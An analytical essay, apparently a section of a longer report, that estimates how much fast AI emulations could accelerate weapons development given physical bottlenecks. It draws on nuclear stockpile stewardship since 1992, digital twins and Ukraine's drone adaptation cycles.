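A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical object, such as one aircraft, that engineers update with data from that object. It could replace some tests by showing how a vehicle has changed since its last test. If sensors show that a missile's joint carried more load than expected in its first flight, engineers can update the twin and use it to decide whether a second flight is safe.

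The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (2024) that digital engineering, which includes digital twins, can improve a programme's cost, schedule and performance when managers apply it properly. It can also reduce the number of physical tests, which are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and which may reveal a weapon to an enemy. But a stolen digital twin might reveal even more than a test flight, and the board warns that digital tools give attackers more ways to break in.

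The board still wants real-world tests in five situations:

- the models are not accurate enough for the purpose
- the models are not yet mature
- the weapon must work in a complicated and contested environment, for example against electronic warfare
- people don't understand well enough how the parts affect one another, as with human behaviour or autonomous systems
- a digital test would cost more than it is worth

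Emulations could make digital tests much cheaper to prepare and bring immature models to maturity sooner, so the last situation on this list would become rarer. They could probably also work out some of the interactions that people now miss. But a model's accuracy in a new environment would still depend on data from that environment. The board recommends using virtual tests as much as possible and validating them with selected real tests.

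Current practice falls well short of this advice. GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies for major programmes and for its faster prototyping route mostly omitted digital twins, although leading companies use them to develop complex products quickly. These two routes account for most of the money the Pentagon spends on acquiring weapons. GAO has also said that the F-35 programme would deliver improvements faster if its developers made more use of digital models that they could test in simulation. Wider use of existing simulators may therefore save a lot of time.

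### Could fast thinkers write much better simulators?

A thousand years of emulated work would probably improve simulation greatly. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan report that preparing a vehicle's shape and dividing the air around it into cells often takes more effort than solving the equations, and that people still do much of this work by hand. Emulations could finish it almost at once. They could also check every numerical method against every old wind-tunnel test, hunt for bugs, and look for better formulas for turbulence. They could use quantum mechanics to calculate some quantities that engineers now measure, such as the rates of chemical reactions in hot air.

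The last possibility weakens the simplest version of the opposing argument, that new conditions always need new measurements. If the underlying laws are known and the computer is large enough, a calculation can sometimes predict what happens under conditions that no laboratory has reproduced. Scientists already do this for small molecules. How far emulations could extend it would depend on computing power as well as thought, because the calculations grow rapidly with the size of the problem. Ball said in 2008 that Boeing had the equations in 1980 but not the hardware, and that it now had better hardware but wanted to solve harder equations.

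The reply is stronger when it concerns the weapon itself. Engineers can't work out from the laws of physics that a worker has left a gap in a seal, or how rough a heat shield is after two minutes of flight. They can include such faults in a simulation once they suspect them, but they have to look at real missiles to find out which ones occur. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) makes a similar compromise, accepting that live tests can't cover every combat scenario and that simulation has to cover the rest, provided that testers keep comparing the simulation's predictions with physical tests.

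Some of the necessary measurements do not require flying a complete weapon. A microscope could measure the roughness of a heat shield in an afternoon, and a small sample on another organization's rocket could show how the shield wears. Emulations would also want to fly a simple vehicle full of sensors before the weapon's design was finished, so that they could correct their models while changes were still easy. The American nuclear laboratories designed Aires Tide to collect measurements of this kind.

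## What the end of nuclear test explosions shows about simulation

The United States set off its last nuclear test explosion under the Nevada desert in September 1992. In the more than thirty years since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge, without exploding a warhead, whether the country's warheads still work. This is the largest case of simulation replacing full tests.

### Replacing the tests

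Losey (2025) counts 1,054 American nuclear tests over nearly half a century (*Experts*, Defense News). President George H. W. Bush suspended testing in 1992, and Bill Clinton extended the pause while his government negotiated a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the pause continued.

Politicians decided to end nuclear test explosions before anybody had shown that simulation could replace them. In *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026), the proceedings of a December 2025 symposium, the former Pentagon official Thomas Scheber complains that the laboratories had no chance to design a last set of tests for checking future computer models. Most of the 1,054 tests had explored new ideas instead.

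According to the National Academies, the laboratories also moved from designing new warheads to looking after an existing stockpile, which then contained eight basic nuclear designs. NNSA, the agency in charge of the stockpile, runs this work as the Stockpile Stewardship Program. Its staff inspect parts for signs of ageing, experiment on materials and components, simulate whole warheads and compare the simulations with records of past nuclear tests.

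Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess the warheads and advise the president on whether any problem requires a nuclear test. The commander of Strategic Command, which would fight a nuclear war, gives a separate opinion. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, reports that these assessments have found no technical need for a test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory completed its thirtieth annual assessment in fiscal year 2025, which included a review in which Livermore and Los Alamos examined each other's warheads.

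In 1997, the Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* forecast that countries could keep their stockpiles safe and reliable for at least several decades through inspection, analysis and remanufacture. The yearly assessments have so far been consistent with that forecast, but they come from the same experts and models whose accuracy is in question, so they do not provide the independent evidence that a nuclear test would.

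### Ten million times the computing

George Miller designed warheads at Livermore in the 1970s and became the laboratory's director in 2006. Miller (2025) reports in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that supercomputers have become ten million times more capable in thirty years, which is a doubling every 15 or 16 months.

In the testing era, designers had to adjust their simulations to match individual tests. Two tests of related designs often needed different adjustments, so matching one test was weak evidence that a simulation would be right about the next design. Miller says that a single model can now match the tests of a broad category of warheads, often with little readjustment. No single approach yet reproduces the whole archive of tests.

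Much of this improvement required faster computers. According to Miller, today's simulations include physics that designers already knew was important but their computers could not handle. Livermore's El Capitan, which the laboratory unveiled in 2024 as the world's most powerful supercomputer, can run 170 high-resolution weapon simulations a day, or one every eight and a half minutes. A machine ten million times slower would need about 160 years for each. Emulated physicists in 1992 could have looked for better shortcuts, but they would have had the same slow computers as everyone else.

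Better thinking also played a part. In the 1960s, Livermore's simulations of its own tests began to show an apparent violation of energy conservation. Physicists took about five decades to solve the puzzle. They needed better theory, better simulations, and new experiments to check the answer, but no new nuclear test. Fast emulations might have found the theory decades earlier, but they would still have needed those experiments.

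### Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion

Stewardship replaced one kind of physical test with several others. At Livermore's Contained Firing Facility, engineers use ordinary explosives to study how weapon components behave, and carried out their 200th experiment in fiscal year 2025. In Nevada, the three laboratories are building Scorpius, a 125-metre accelerator 300 metres underground, to take measurements during experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppliers need about three more years to deliver the rest of its nearly 1,000 power units. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, describes another facility that a three-year-old startup is building in Albuquerque. The startup hopes to expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast there by the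 end of the decade.

The best-known facility is the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Livermore that squeezes tiny capsules of fusion fuel. In December 2022 its physicists achieved ignition, meaning the fusion reactions released more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Miller regards this as evidence that the methods of stewardship work, because the physicists relied on the same kinds of simulation, instruments and materials science that stewardship uses.

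The history of NIF also shows how simulations can mislead. Livermore planned to reach ignition by 2012, and its models predicted that it could. The early experiments fell far short, and the physicists spent another ten years changing the capsules, the laser pulses and the models. They discovered the error because they could fire the laser and measure the result. Nobody in the United States has been able to check a simulation of a complete warhead this way since 1992.

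NNSA's budget for research, testing and engineering is about $3.3 billion a year. At that rate, thirty years of stewardship would cost nearly $100 billion. Nuclear testing cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, but that was on top of what the laboratories were spending on research and computers. Miller expects a new test programme to cost substantially more than $1.65 billion a year because safety and environmental rules have become stricter. He thinks it would wreck the research budget.

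### Aircraft that nobody has flown

Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, is a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to resume testing. In a September 2025 paper he compared stewardship, in most cases, to putting new aircraft into service without flying them first. He argued that engineers test almost every other finished product before using it, that the yearly assessments have become partly political, and that the laboratories have an interest in defending an expensive programme. Miller replied in a paper two months later.

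Schneider's strongest evidence comes from an earlier pause in US testing, from 1958 to 1961, when the laboratories kept adding new warheads to the stockpile. At the National Institute for Public Policy symposium, Schneider said that four designs in the 1961 stockpile had problems that only more nuclear tests could resolve. A large fraction of the warheads on the Polaris submarine missile would have been duds. About a third of the warhead designs fielded after 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems.

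Schneider took several of these facts from a 1987 Livermore report whose lead author was George Miller. In March 1992 Miller told Congress that the country was not ready for much stricter limits on testing. He has since changed his mind, which makes him a more persuasive witness than a lifelong opponent of testing would be. But he also helped create the stewardship programme, so he is defending some of his own work.

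Miller answers that most of these faults date from the early development of the modern stockpile and are extremely unlikely to recur. Today's simulations can explain many of the old anomalies. He also rejects the comparison with aircraft. Airlines and air forces learn how reliable an aircraft is from thousands of flights, but nobody ever tested any type of warhead in statistically meaningful numbers. Nine successful explosions, about the average for each type, would show with 90% confidence only that a warhead works at least 77% of the time, according to the success-run formula.

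The tests also differed from real use. Very few weapons were ever exploded in conditions close to those they were designed for. A former chief scientist of NNSA adds in NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal* that the test devices were special versions full of instruments. Designers usually intended the tests to succeed, so they revealed little about how close a warhead was to failing. Miller concludes that certification always depended on expert judgement, and that stewardship has given the experts better information.

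Miller is right that explosions never proved the warheads reliable, but a few tests can still expose a serious flaw, as they can with missiles. In 1974, for example, he joined a team designing part of a bomb called the B77. The design used new ideas for which the available tools were inadequate, and it did not perform as expected. Miller took over, and the team designed, built and successfully tested a replacement in about four months. He tells the story to show how fast a well-run organisation can work, but it is also a case of experts learning from a test that their judgement had been wrong.

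Scheber gives two examples of problems that the pause has left unsettled. One warhead still in the stockpile failed a test before 1992, and nobody has explained why. The laboratories changed its design and servicing but have not confirmed the repair with an explosion. In another warhead, a moving part that let the military choose between different effects might not have worked properly. The laboratories disabled the choice instead of repairing the part and testing it, which was a sensible way to keep the weapon dependable but made it less useful.

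Miller accepts that the method is valid only while changes stay close to designs in the test archive and leave a large enough margin against failure. This limit matters more for future weapons, because the laboratories have validated their models within the archive and a new concept would require extrapolating beyond it.

### Warheads close to the old ones

Two American warheads now in development will show how much the laboratories are willing to do without nuclear test explosions. The W87-1 will replace an older warhead on land-based missiles. Livermore calls it the first modern warhead made entirely from newly manufactured parts. The laboratory expects to certify it without a nuclear explosion and expects the first one to leave the factory in fiscal year 2033. Its engineers carried out two large non-nuclear explosive tests in spring 2025.

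The W93, a warhead for submarine missiles, is the first new American nuclear weapon in development in nearly 30 years. The laboratories plan to certify it without a nuclear explosion too. Both programmes use designs that resemble earlier ones. Miller compares the warheads refurbished so far to a restored 1980s Chevrolet. He says designers are starting to consider warheads that differ from tested ones in some details but have a similar size, weight and power. He considers these harder to judge than an ageing part but easier than a completely untested concept.

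Designers can also rely less on accurate predictions by building in more margin. If a simulation might be wrong by 10%, a warhead that would still work with an error of 30% is a fairly safe choice. The added margin sacrifices some performance, as it does when hypersonic missile engineers use thicker shells to allow for uncertainty. A country seeking the largest possible military advantage would be less able to accept that loss.

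The non-nuclear parts of the W93 still have to survive reentry, and engineers can test this in flight. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*, from August 2026, describes a flight called Atrax from Kauai, Hawaii. A three-stage research rocket carried a vehicle with sensors that measured the forces of the air on its outer surface and the vibration inside. Such tests usually measure only the vibration. Engineers can now compare the data with their models of heat, airflow and structure separately to find out which one is wrong.

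Atrax took only about 18 months from funding to completion, partly because the vehicle did not have to look like the final one. It flew about two years before the W93's first scheduled flight test, which suggests that test is planned for around 2028. Like Aires Tide, Atrax flew only to collect measurements. Such flights may add little time to a programme if engineers run them alongside the design work.

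### Factories as the bottleneck

Warhead programmes have become slower since nuclear tests ended. If tests had been the main thing holding back new warheads, removing that slow physical step would have made the programmes faster. Schneider blames stewardship, which he says has made refurbishing a warhead several times as expensive as developing the original. Miller blames the factories, which he calls fragile, slow and unable to deal with several problems at once.

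Brandon Williams, who oversees production as NNSA's head, agrees with Miller about the factories. He said in an interview that stewardship science had been essential but had come "at the expense of production" (Salem, September 2026, *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*). NNSA is now trying to produce more plutonium parts and rebuild industries that shrank after the Cold War.

The W87-1's date also depends on the Sentinel missile, which will carry the warhead. Livermore adjusted its plans to match the missile's delayed flight schedule, and faster simulation could not bring the warhead into service before the missile. The end of nuclear testing therefore removed one physical step, but physical work would still limit fast emulations because factories and missiles became the longest part of the process.

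The four-month B77 redesign supports this reading. In 1974 Miller's team relied on human designers and primitive computers and had to carry out a nuclear test, but it finished quickly because the factories and test site were ready. The team redesigned only one part of one bomb, though, so this is poor evidence for how long a complete warhead would take.

### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order confused specialists. In a podcast, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads. Some people thought the president meant missile tests.

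Members of his cabinet explained the order differently. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that resuming testing was a responsible way to make sure the weapons worked. Two days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that the planned tests concerned the other parts of a weapon and were "not nuclear explosions."

The military has not asked for explosions on technical grounds. At the symposium in December, Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, said that the laboratories' scientists had advised each commander of Strategic Command that nuclear testing was not necessary at present, and that the commanders had passed this view on to the defence and energy secretaries. Miller supports this position until a yearly assessment finds otherwise.

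The argument for the order mainly concerns other countries' actions. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes State Department official Thomas DiNanno, who told a United Nations conference in February that "equal basis" referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests. DiNanno said China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. International monitors recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. In October 2025, however, the admiral who was taking over Strategic Command had told Congress that neither country had conducted a nuclear explosive test.

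Any secret tests were probably small, and experts disagree about the value of small tests. Schneider cites a former Livermore director, John Foster, who thought that even very small nuclear explosions could give high confidence in some aspects of a weapon's performance. George Miller says that the smallest ones, which the United States tried during the 1958 to 1961 testing pause, reveal too little to justify their cost. He prefers non-nuclear experiments with good instruments.

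The order had not led to any announced American nuclear explosion by 30 September 2026. On that day the NNSA set off ordinary chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve US detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

### No new concept to try it on

The pause in testing can't show how well simulation would replace tests for a really new weapon, because the United States stopped developing such weapons at about the same time. *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the end of testing froze the performance of American warheads while China's improved. But American governments also restricted work on new warheads and let the factories shrink. China tested openly until 1996, and Schneider himself says it benefited from espionage and better computers, so it is difficult to tell how much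 of the difference came from the end of American testing.

Payne (2026) notes in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?* that the yearly assessments cover the existing stockpile and not any new kind of weapon the country might want. Even if they are completely right about the old warheads, they may provide little evidence about whether the laboratories could trust an unfamiliar design.

Emulations could get more evidence out of the old tests. A laboratory could hide the results of 200 of them, give the rest to a team of physicists, and ask the team to predict the missing results. Today's experts would find it hard to make these predictions blind, because they know the archive and have spent careers making their models match it. Emulations of physicists who had never seen the archive could write new models and predict the hidden results without that prior knowledge. Different teams could repeat the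 exercise with different tests hidden. This would show how reliably a model carries over from one old design to another, though all the designs would still date from 1992 or earlier.

Emulation could also preserve designers' experience. Schneider says the United States now has its least experienced warhead designers since the late 1940s. Anyone who designed a device for a test in 1992 is now near or past retirement. A brain emulation of such a person would remember predictions that failed, an experience younger designers have never had. Miller considers overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories and thinks a few tests that went as planned might make it worse. He suggests an outside review of all the classified evidence, since the last one was in 1999.

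The method also depends on a store of past test data that most programmes lack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* credits the American advantage to advanced computing and data from more than 1,000 explosions. Iain Boyd estimates that American designers of hypersonic missiles can draw on only about one test flight for every 50 nuclear tests.

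## How far different kinds of weapon are held back

Amdahl's law limits how much fast emulations can speed up the development of a particular weapon, but a government could choose to develop a different weapon. If a new warhead must wait years for a factory while a new version of a drone can fly next week, the government could put most of its emulated engineers to work on drones. Its armed forces might then improve much faster than the limit for warheads suggests.

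### Moving to faster work

MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument about technology as a whole in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Overall progress is an average across fields, so it could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress.

Suppose an army divides its research equally between radio software, which emulations speed up 20 times, and missiles, which they do not speed up at all. If these are separate projects, the army's average rate of progress rises to 10.5 times what it was, the average of 20 and 1. If they are two halves of a single weapon, and one has to follow the other, the weapon is developed only 1.9 times as fast, because 1/(0.5/20 + 0.5) is 1.9.

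Fast minds might also prefer work that involves little waiting. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises his view that a much faster mind might cope with a slow outside world partly by living in a virtual one.

Ukraine has already made a shift of this kind during its war with Russia, using drones for some of the work of artillery, partly because shells were at times scarce. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of just one type, which a pilot steers through video goggles. Small drones now account for 60 to 70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment.

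In a footnote qualifying their argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a field can shrink as it becomes more productive if people do not want much more of what it produces. Suppose software becomes 20 times cheaper to write, but the army needs only twice as much of it. Spending on software falls to a tenth of its old level, and its share of the research budget drops from 50% to 9%. The army's average speedup, weighted by spending, falls from 10.5 times to 2.7 times.

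### Weapons that only a slow field can supply

An average speedup is also of little use for predicting when a particular weapon will arrive. Epoch AI argues that even if AI multiplied the world's output a hundredfold, we would not know from that whether anyone could build molecular nanotechnology. Similarly, an army whose research speeds up 10.5 times on average may still not have a better missile.

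The atomic bomb came from a field where progress was slow. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945. To show how little time leaders would have to make decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the same history running ten times faster, with three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima. But the factories would also have had to be built ten times faster, because the project spent most of its money on plants that produced uranium and plutonium. If the government had moved its physicists to a faster field, such as radar, it would have improved its radar but would not have built the bomb.

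Ukraine's air defences show the same problem. Nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered drones were getting through at the beginning of summer 2026, but by December Ukraine was intercepting 77.4% of them, according to official Ukrainian figures cited in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch 2026). Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their interception rate in 2026 at 10.2%. To stop them, Ukraine depends on a few American Patriot batteries and on interceptors delivered from abroad, and making millions of drones has not closed this gap in its defences.

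The most important advantage in a slow field might be the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can strike back. In a November 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed whether AI could make this possible. According to Rodriguez's summary, they argue that AI cannot give any country total dominance as long as its rivals can retaliate.

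Submarines are the hardest part of such a force to find. According to an article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, advanced AI might improve sensors dramatically, but physics limits how much of a submarine's engine noise can travel through churning seawater. Emulations could analyse the recordings better, but they could not recover sound that never reached the microphone.

An attacker would also need to stop any missiles that survived the first strike. According to *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors that each work 55% of the time. With one fired at each incoming warhead, they would stop about 24. The essay suggests that AI could make production cheap enough to afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. At 100 a day, making 100,000 would take nearly three years, and the rival might notice.

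Others expect the protection to be temporary. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, nuclear weapons only give a country time to build forces that are harder to destroy, and without comparable AI it will not build them fast enough. This is plausible if the gap in AI stays large for many years. But slow physical work would still determine how much time the weaker side has, and a lead of one to three years might not be enough to overcome its deterrent.

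The decisive weapon could also come from a field where research moves quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) gives the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. Such an attack would involve almost no physical work.

### Five kinds of weapon

The table gives a rough judgement of how much sooner emulations could get a better weapon to the troops if they thought and decided 100 times faster than people but had to use today's workshops and factories.

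| Kind of weapon | Slowest physical step | Can tests run in parallel? | How good is simulation? | Judged speedup and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and tactics for existing equipment | Trying the change on real equipment | Yes, on every spare vehicle | Good, because engineers can check it against the real equipment | About 10 times or more, because nobody has to build anything |
| Small, cheap drones | Getting parts and assembling them | Yes, by the thousand | Fair, but weak on the enemy's next countermeasure | 2 to 13 times, because a new version can fly within about a week |
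| Missiles and aircraft | Building and flying one version after another | Partly, because each redesign waits for the last flight | Good in familiar conditions, poor at the extremes | 2 to 4 times, because every cycle takes months |
| Nuclear warheads | Rebuilding factories and making parts | Yes for parts, but there are no full tests | Good close to designs that people have exploded | Less than 2 times, because factories and missiles set the date |
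| Weapons that rest on unknown physics or materials | Finding out whether the effect exists, then qualifying the material | Yes for early samples, much less for a complete weapon | Poor, because there are few measurements to check it against | Impossible to estimate, because nobody knows how many experiments it needs |

The estimate for software comes from the X-62A, the F-16 with AI pilots, which made its 21 test flights about 13 days apart. If emulated programmers had rewritten the software overnight and the aircraft had flown daily, the flights would have taken three weeks, making the testing about 13 times faster. Maintenance might prevent daily flights, but a second aircraft would help.

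An old missile can be made more dangerous without a new factory. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Ukraine intercepted 37% of Russian ballistic missiles in August 2025 but only 6% in September. Russia had probably changed how the missiles fly as they approach their targets.

*Iskander*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious. Reports mention new software, but better decoys or a steeper flight path might also explain the fall in the interception rate. Ukraine usually intercepts most or none of the missiles in an attack, so a few attacks can change a month's figure a lot. RUSI still finds a downward trend since about 2024, with a brief recovery in mid-2025. This is good evidence that existing weapons can improve quickly, but not that software was the cause.

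The estimate for warheads is the least certain of the four, because nobody has published how much of a warhead programme is physical work. The estimate is based on the state of American factories, so a country whose production lines were already running might do better.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several weapons that a burst of fast research might produce, and some would arrive sooner than others. Swarms of tiny drones seem the quickest, since engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee. Much larger nuclear arsenals would depend on factories. Atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble objects by guiding individual molecules, belongs in the last row of the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living cells already build things this way, so some version is possible, but this gives little idea of how long engineers would need to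 develop one.

### How quickly drones change in Ukraine

Phachulia (2026) writes in *Innovation Under Fire* that the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to weeks or even days. Most estimates for drones are longer. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, told the think tank CEPA that both sides develop new drones and defences in two weeks to three months. Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone project, said in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

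The best-documented example is the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. It is about 3.5 metres long, much larger than the drones soldiers fly at the front, but still cheap. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) uses captured wreckage and other evidence to trace how the drone changed. During 2025, Russia fitted new versions of its anti-jamming antenna every two or three months as Ukrainian jamming improved. One drone that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a part that workers had installed on 8 October, so it went from the factory to combat within a week.

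Larger changes took longer. Engineers first tried an improvised communications module in November 2023, but it became standard only in early 2025. Russia kept the original Iranian airframe until 2026, even after a jet engine had made the drone too fast for it. Russia had to reorganise its production lines to build a stronger airframe, and it cut its output of attack drones while it did so.

Molloy, who drew on 38 interviews with soldiers, engineers and officials, attributes the short cycles to constant pressure from an opponent that also keeps adapting. Emulations could respond to a new form of jamming within hours, but only after the enemy had used it. Berlinska wants Ukrainian engineers to forecast Russian developments six to twelve months ahead. Fast emulations could do this well, and could prepare responses to dozens of possible changes before any appeared.

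The supply of parts can also hold drones back. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable to prevent jamming. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, which has reduced Russia's use of these drones. Both sides import most of the cable from China. ISW, an American research group, credits Chinese support with helping Russia develop and mass-produce drones that resist jamming. Nearly all Ukrainian drones used Chinese components in the first year of the war, but only about 38% did by 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Ukraine reduced this dependence by building up domestic suppliers over several years.

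More designs do not necessarily produce faster progress. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Ukraine has approved two or three new drone models a day in 2026, while Russia has picked the most effective designs and mass-produced them. Yet CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* reports that Ukrainian front-line commanders think Russian drone innovation is now probably slightly ahead, partly because Russia concentrates on a few models. But the Council on Foreign Relations credits Ukrainian innovation with reversing Russia's gains on the ground. The lead is hard to measure, but an army that received a thousand new designs a day from emulations would still have to choose a few to build.

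Organisation matters too, because designers need to hear what went wrong. A 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that an American airborne brigade would go to war today with worse small drones than it had in 2022, despite billions of dollars of Pentagon spending. The brigade's drone operators said nobody had ever asked for their opinion of the equipment. CSIS says that American rules require a formal proposal for each change to a weapon already in service. Emulations could write the proposals quickly, but somebody would still have to talk to the operators and let the factory make the change.

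The Geran and Bendett's estimate suggest how much time emulations could save. If parts are in stock and the physical work takes a week, instant thinking and approval would cut a two-week cycle to one week, a speedup of 2, and a three-month cycle to one week, a speedup of about 13. The lower figure is probably closer for teams that already work quickly. If both sides had emulations, both would approach a one-week cycle, and neither would necessarily gain a lead.

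### The ten-year programme again

The fictional ten-year programme described earlier has 75 months of thinking and decisions and 45 months of physical steps. The next table shows how long the programme takes when each part speeds up by different amounts, with the speedup in brackets.

| Speed of thinking and decisions | Physical steps as today | Building and testing take half as long | Every physical step takes a tenth as long |
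|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 120 months (1) | 102.5 months (1.2) | 79.5 months (1.5) |
| 10 times faster | 52.5 months (2.3) | 35 months (3.4) | 12 months (10) |
| 100 times faster | 45.75 months (2.6) | 28.25 months (4.2) | 5.25 months (23) |
| 1,000 times faster | 45.1 months (2.7) | 27.6 months (4.4) | 4.6 months (26) |

Once thinking and decisions are 100 times faster, halving the time for building and testing saves 17.5 months, and making every physical step ten times faster saves 40.5 months. Another tenfold increase in the speed of thought saves only about three weeks in every column.

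A small speedup in thinking and decisions is enough to make the physical steps the better place to save time. At today's speed, cutting a tenth off the thinking and decisions saves 7.5 months, while cutting a tenth off the physical steps saves 4.5. The two savings are equal once thinking and decisions are 1.67 times faster than now (75 months divided by 45). A tenth off thinking and decisions saves about three weeks when they are ten times faster, and about two days when they are 100 times faster.

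Faster thinking becomes more valuable again if the physical steps get shorter. Thinking 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall speedup from 10 to 23 in the last column, but only from 2.3 to 2.6 in the first. A government that expects robot factories would therefore have more reason to pay for faster emulations.

The speedup of 23 is within the seven-to-thirty range that Aschenbrenner's scenario needs, while 4.2 is too low. But cutting the time for every physical step tenfold would leave only 3.5 months for building and testing and one month for materials. An oven test at 85°C that reproduces ten years of storage takes 38 days, so it would overrun the month for materials unless it started early or the government accepted a shorter shelf life. Even if test ranges were available and workshops were fast, a test-fix-test cycle for a hypersonic missile would take about two months. The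 3.5 months would allow only one such cycle, but about 15 one-week cycles for a drone.
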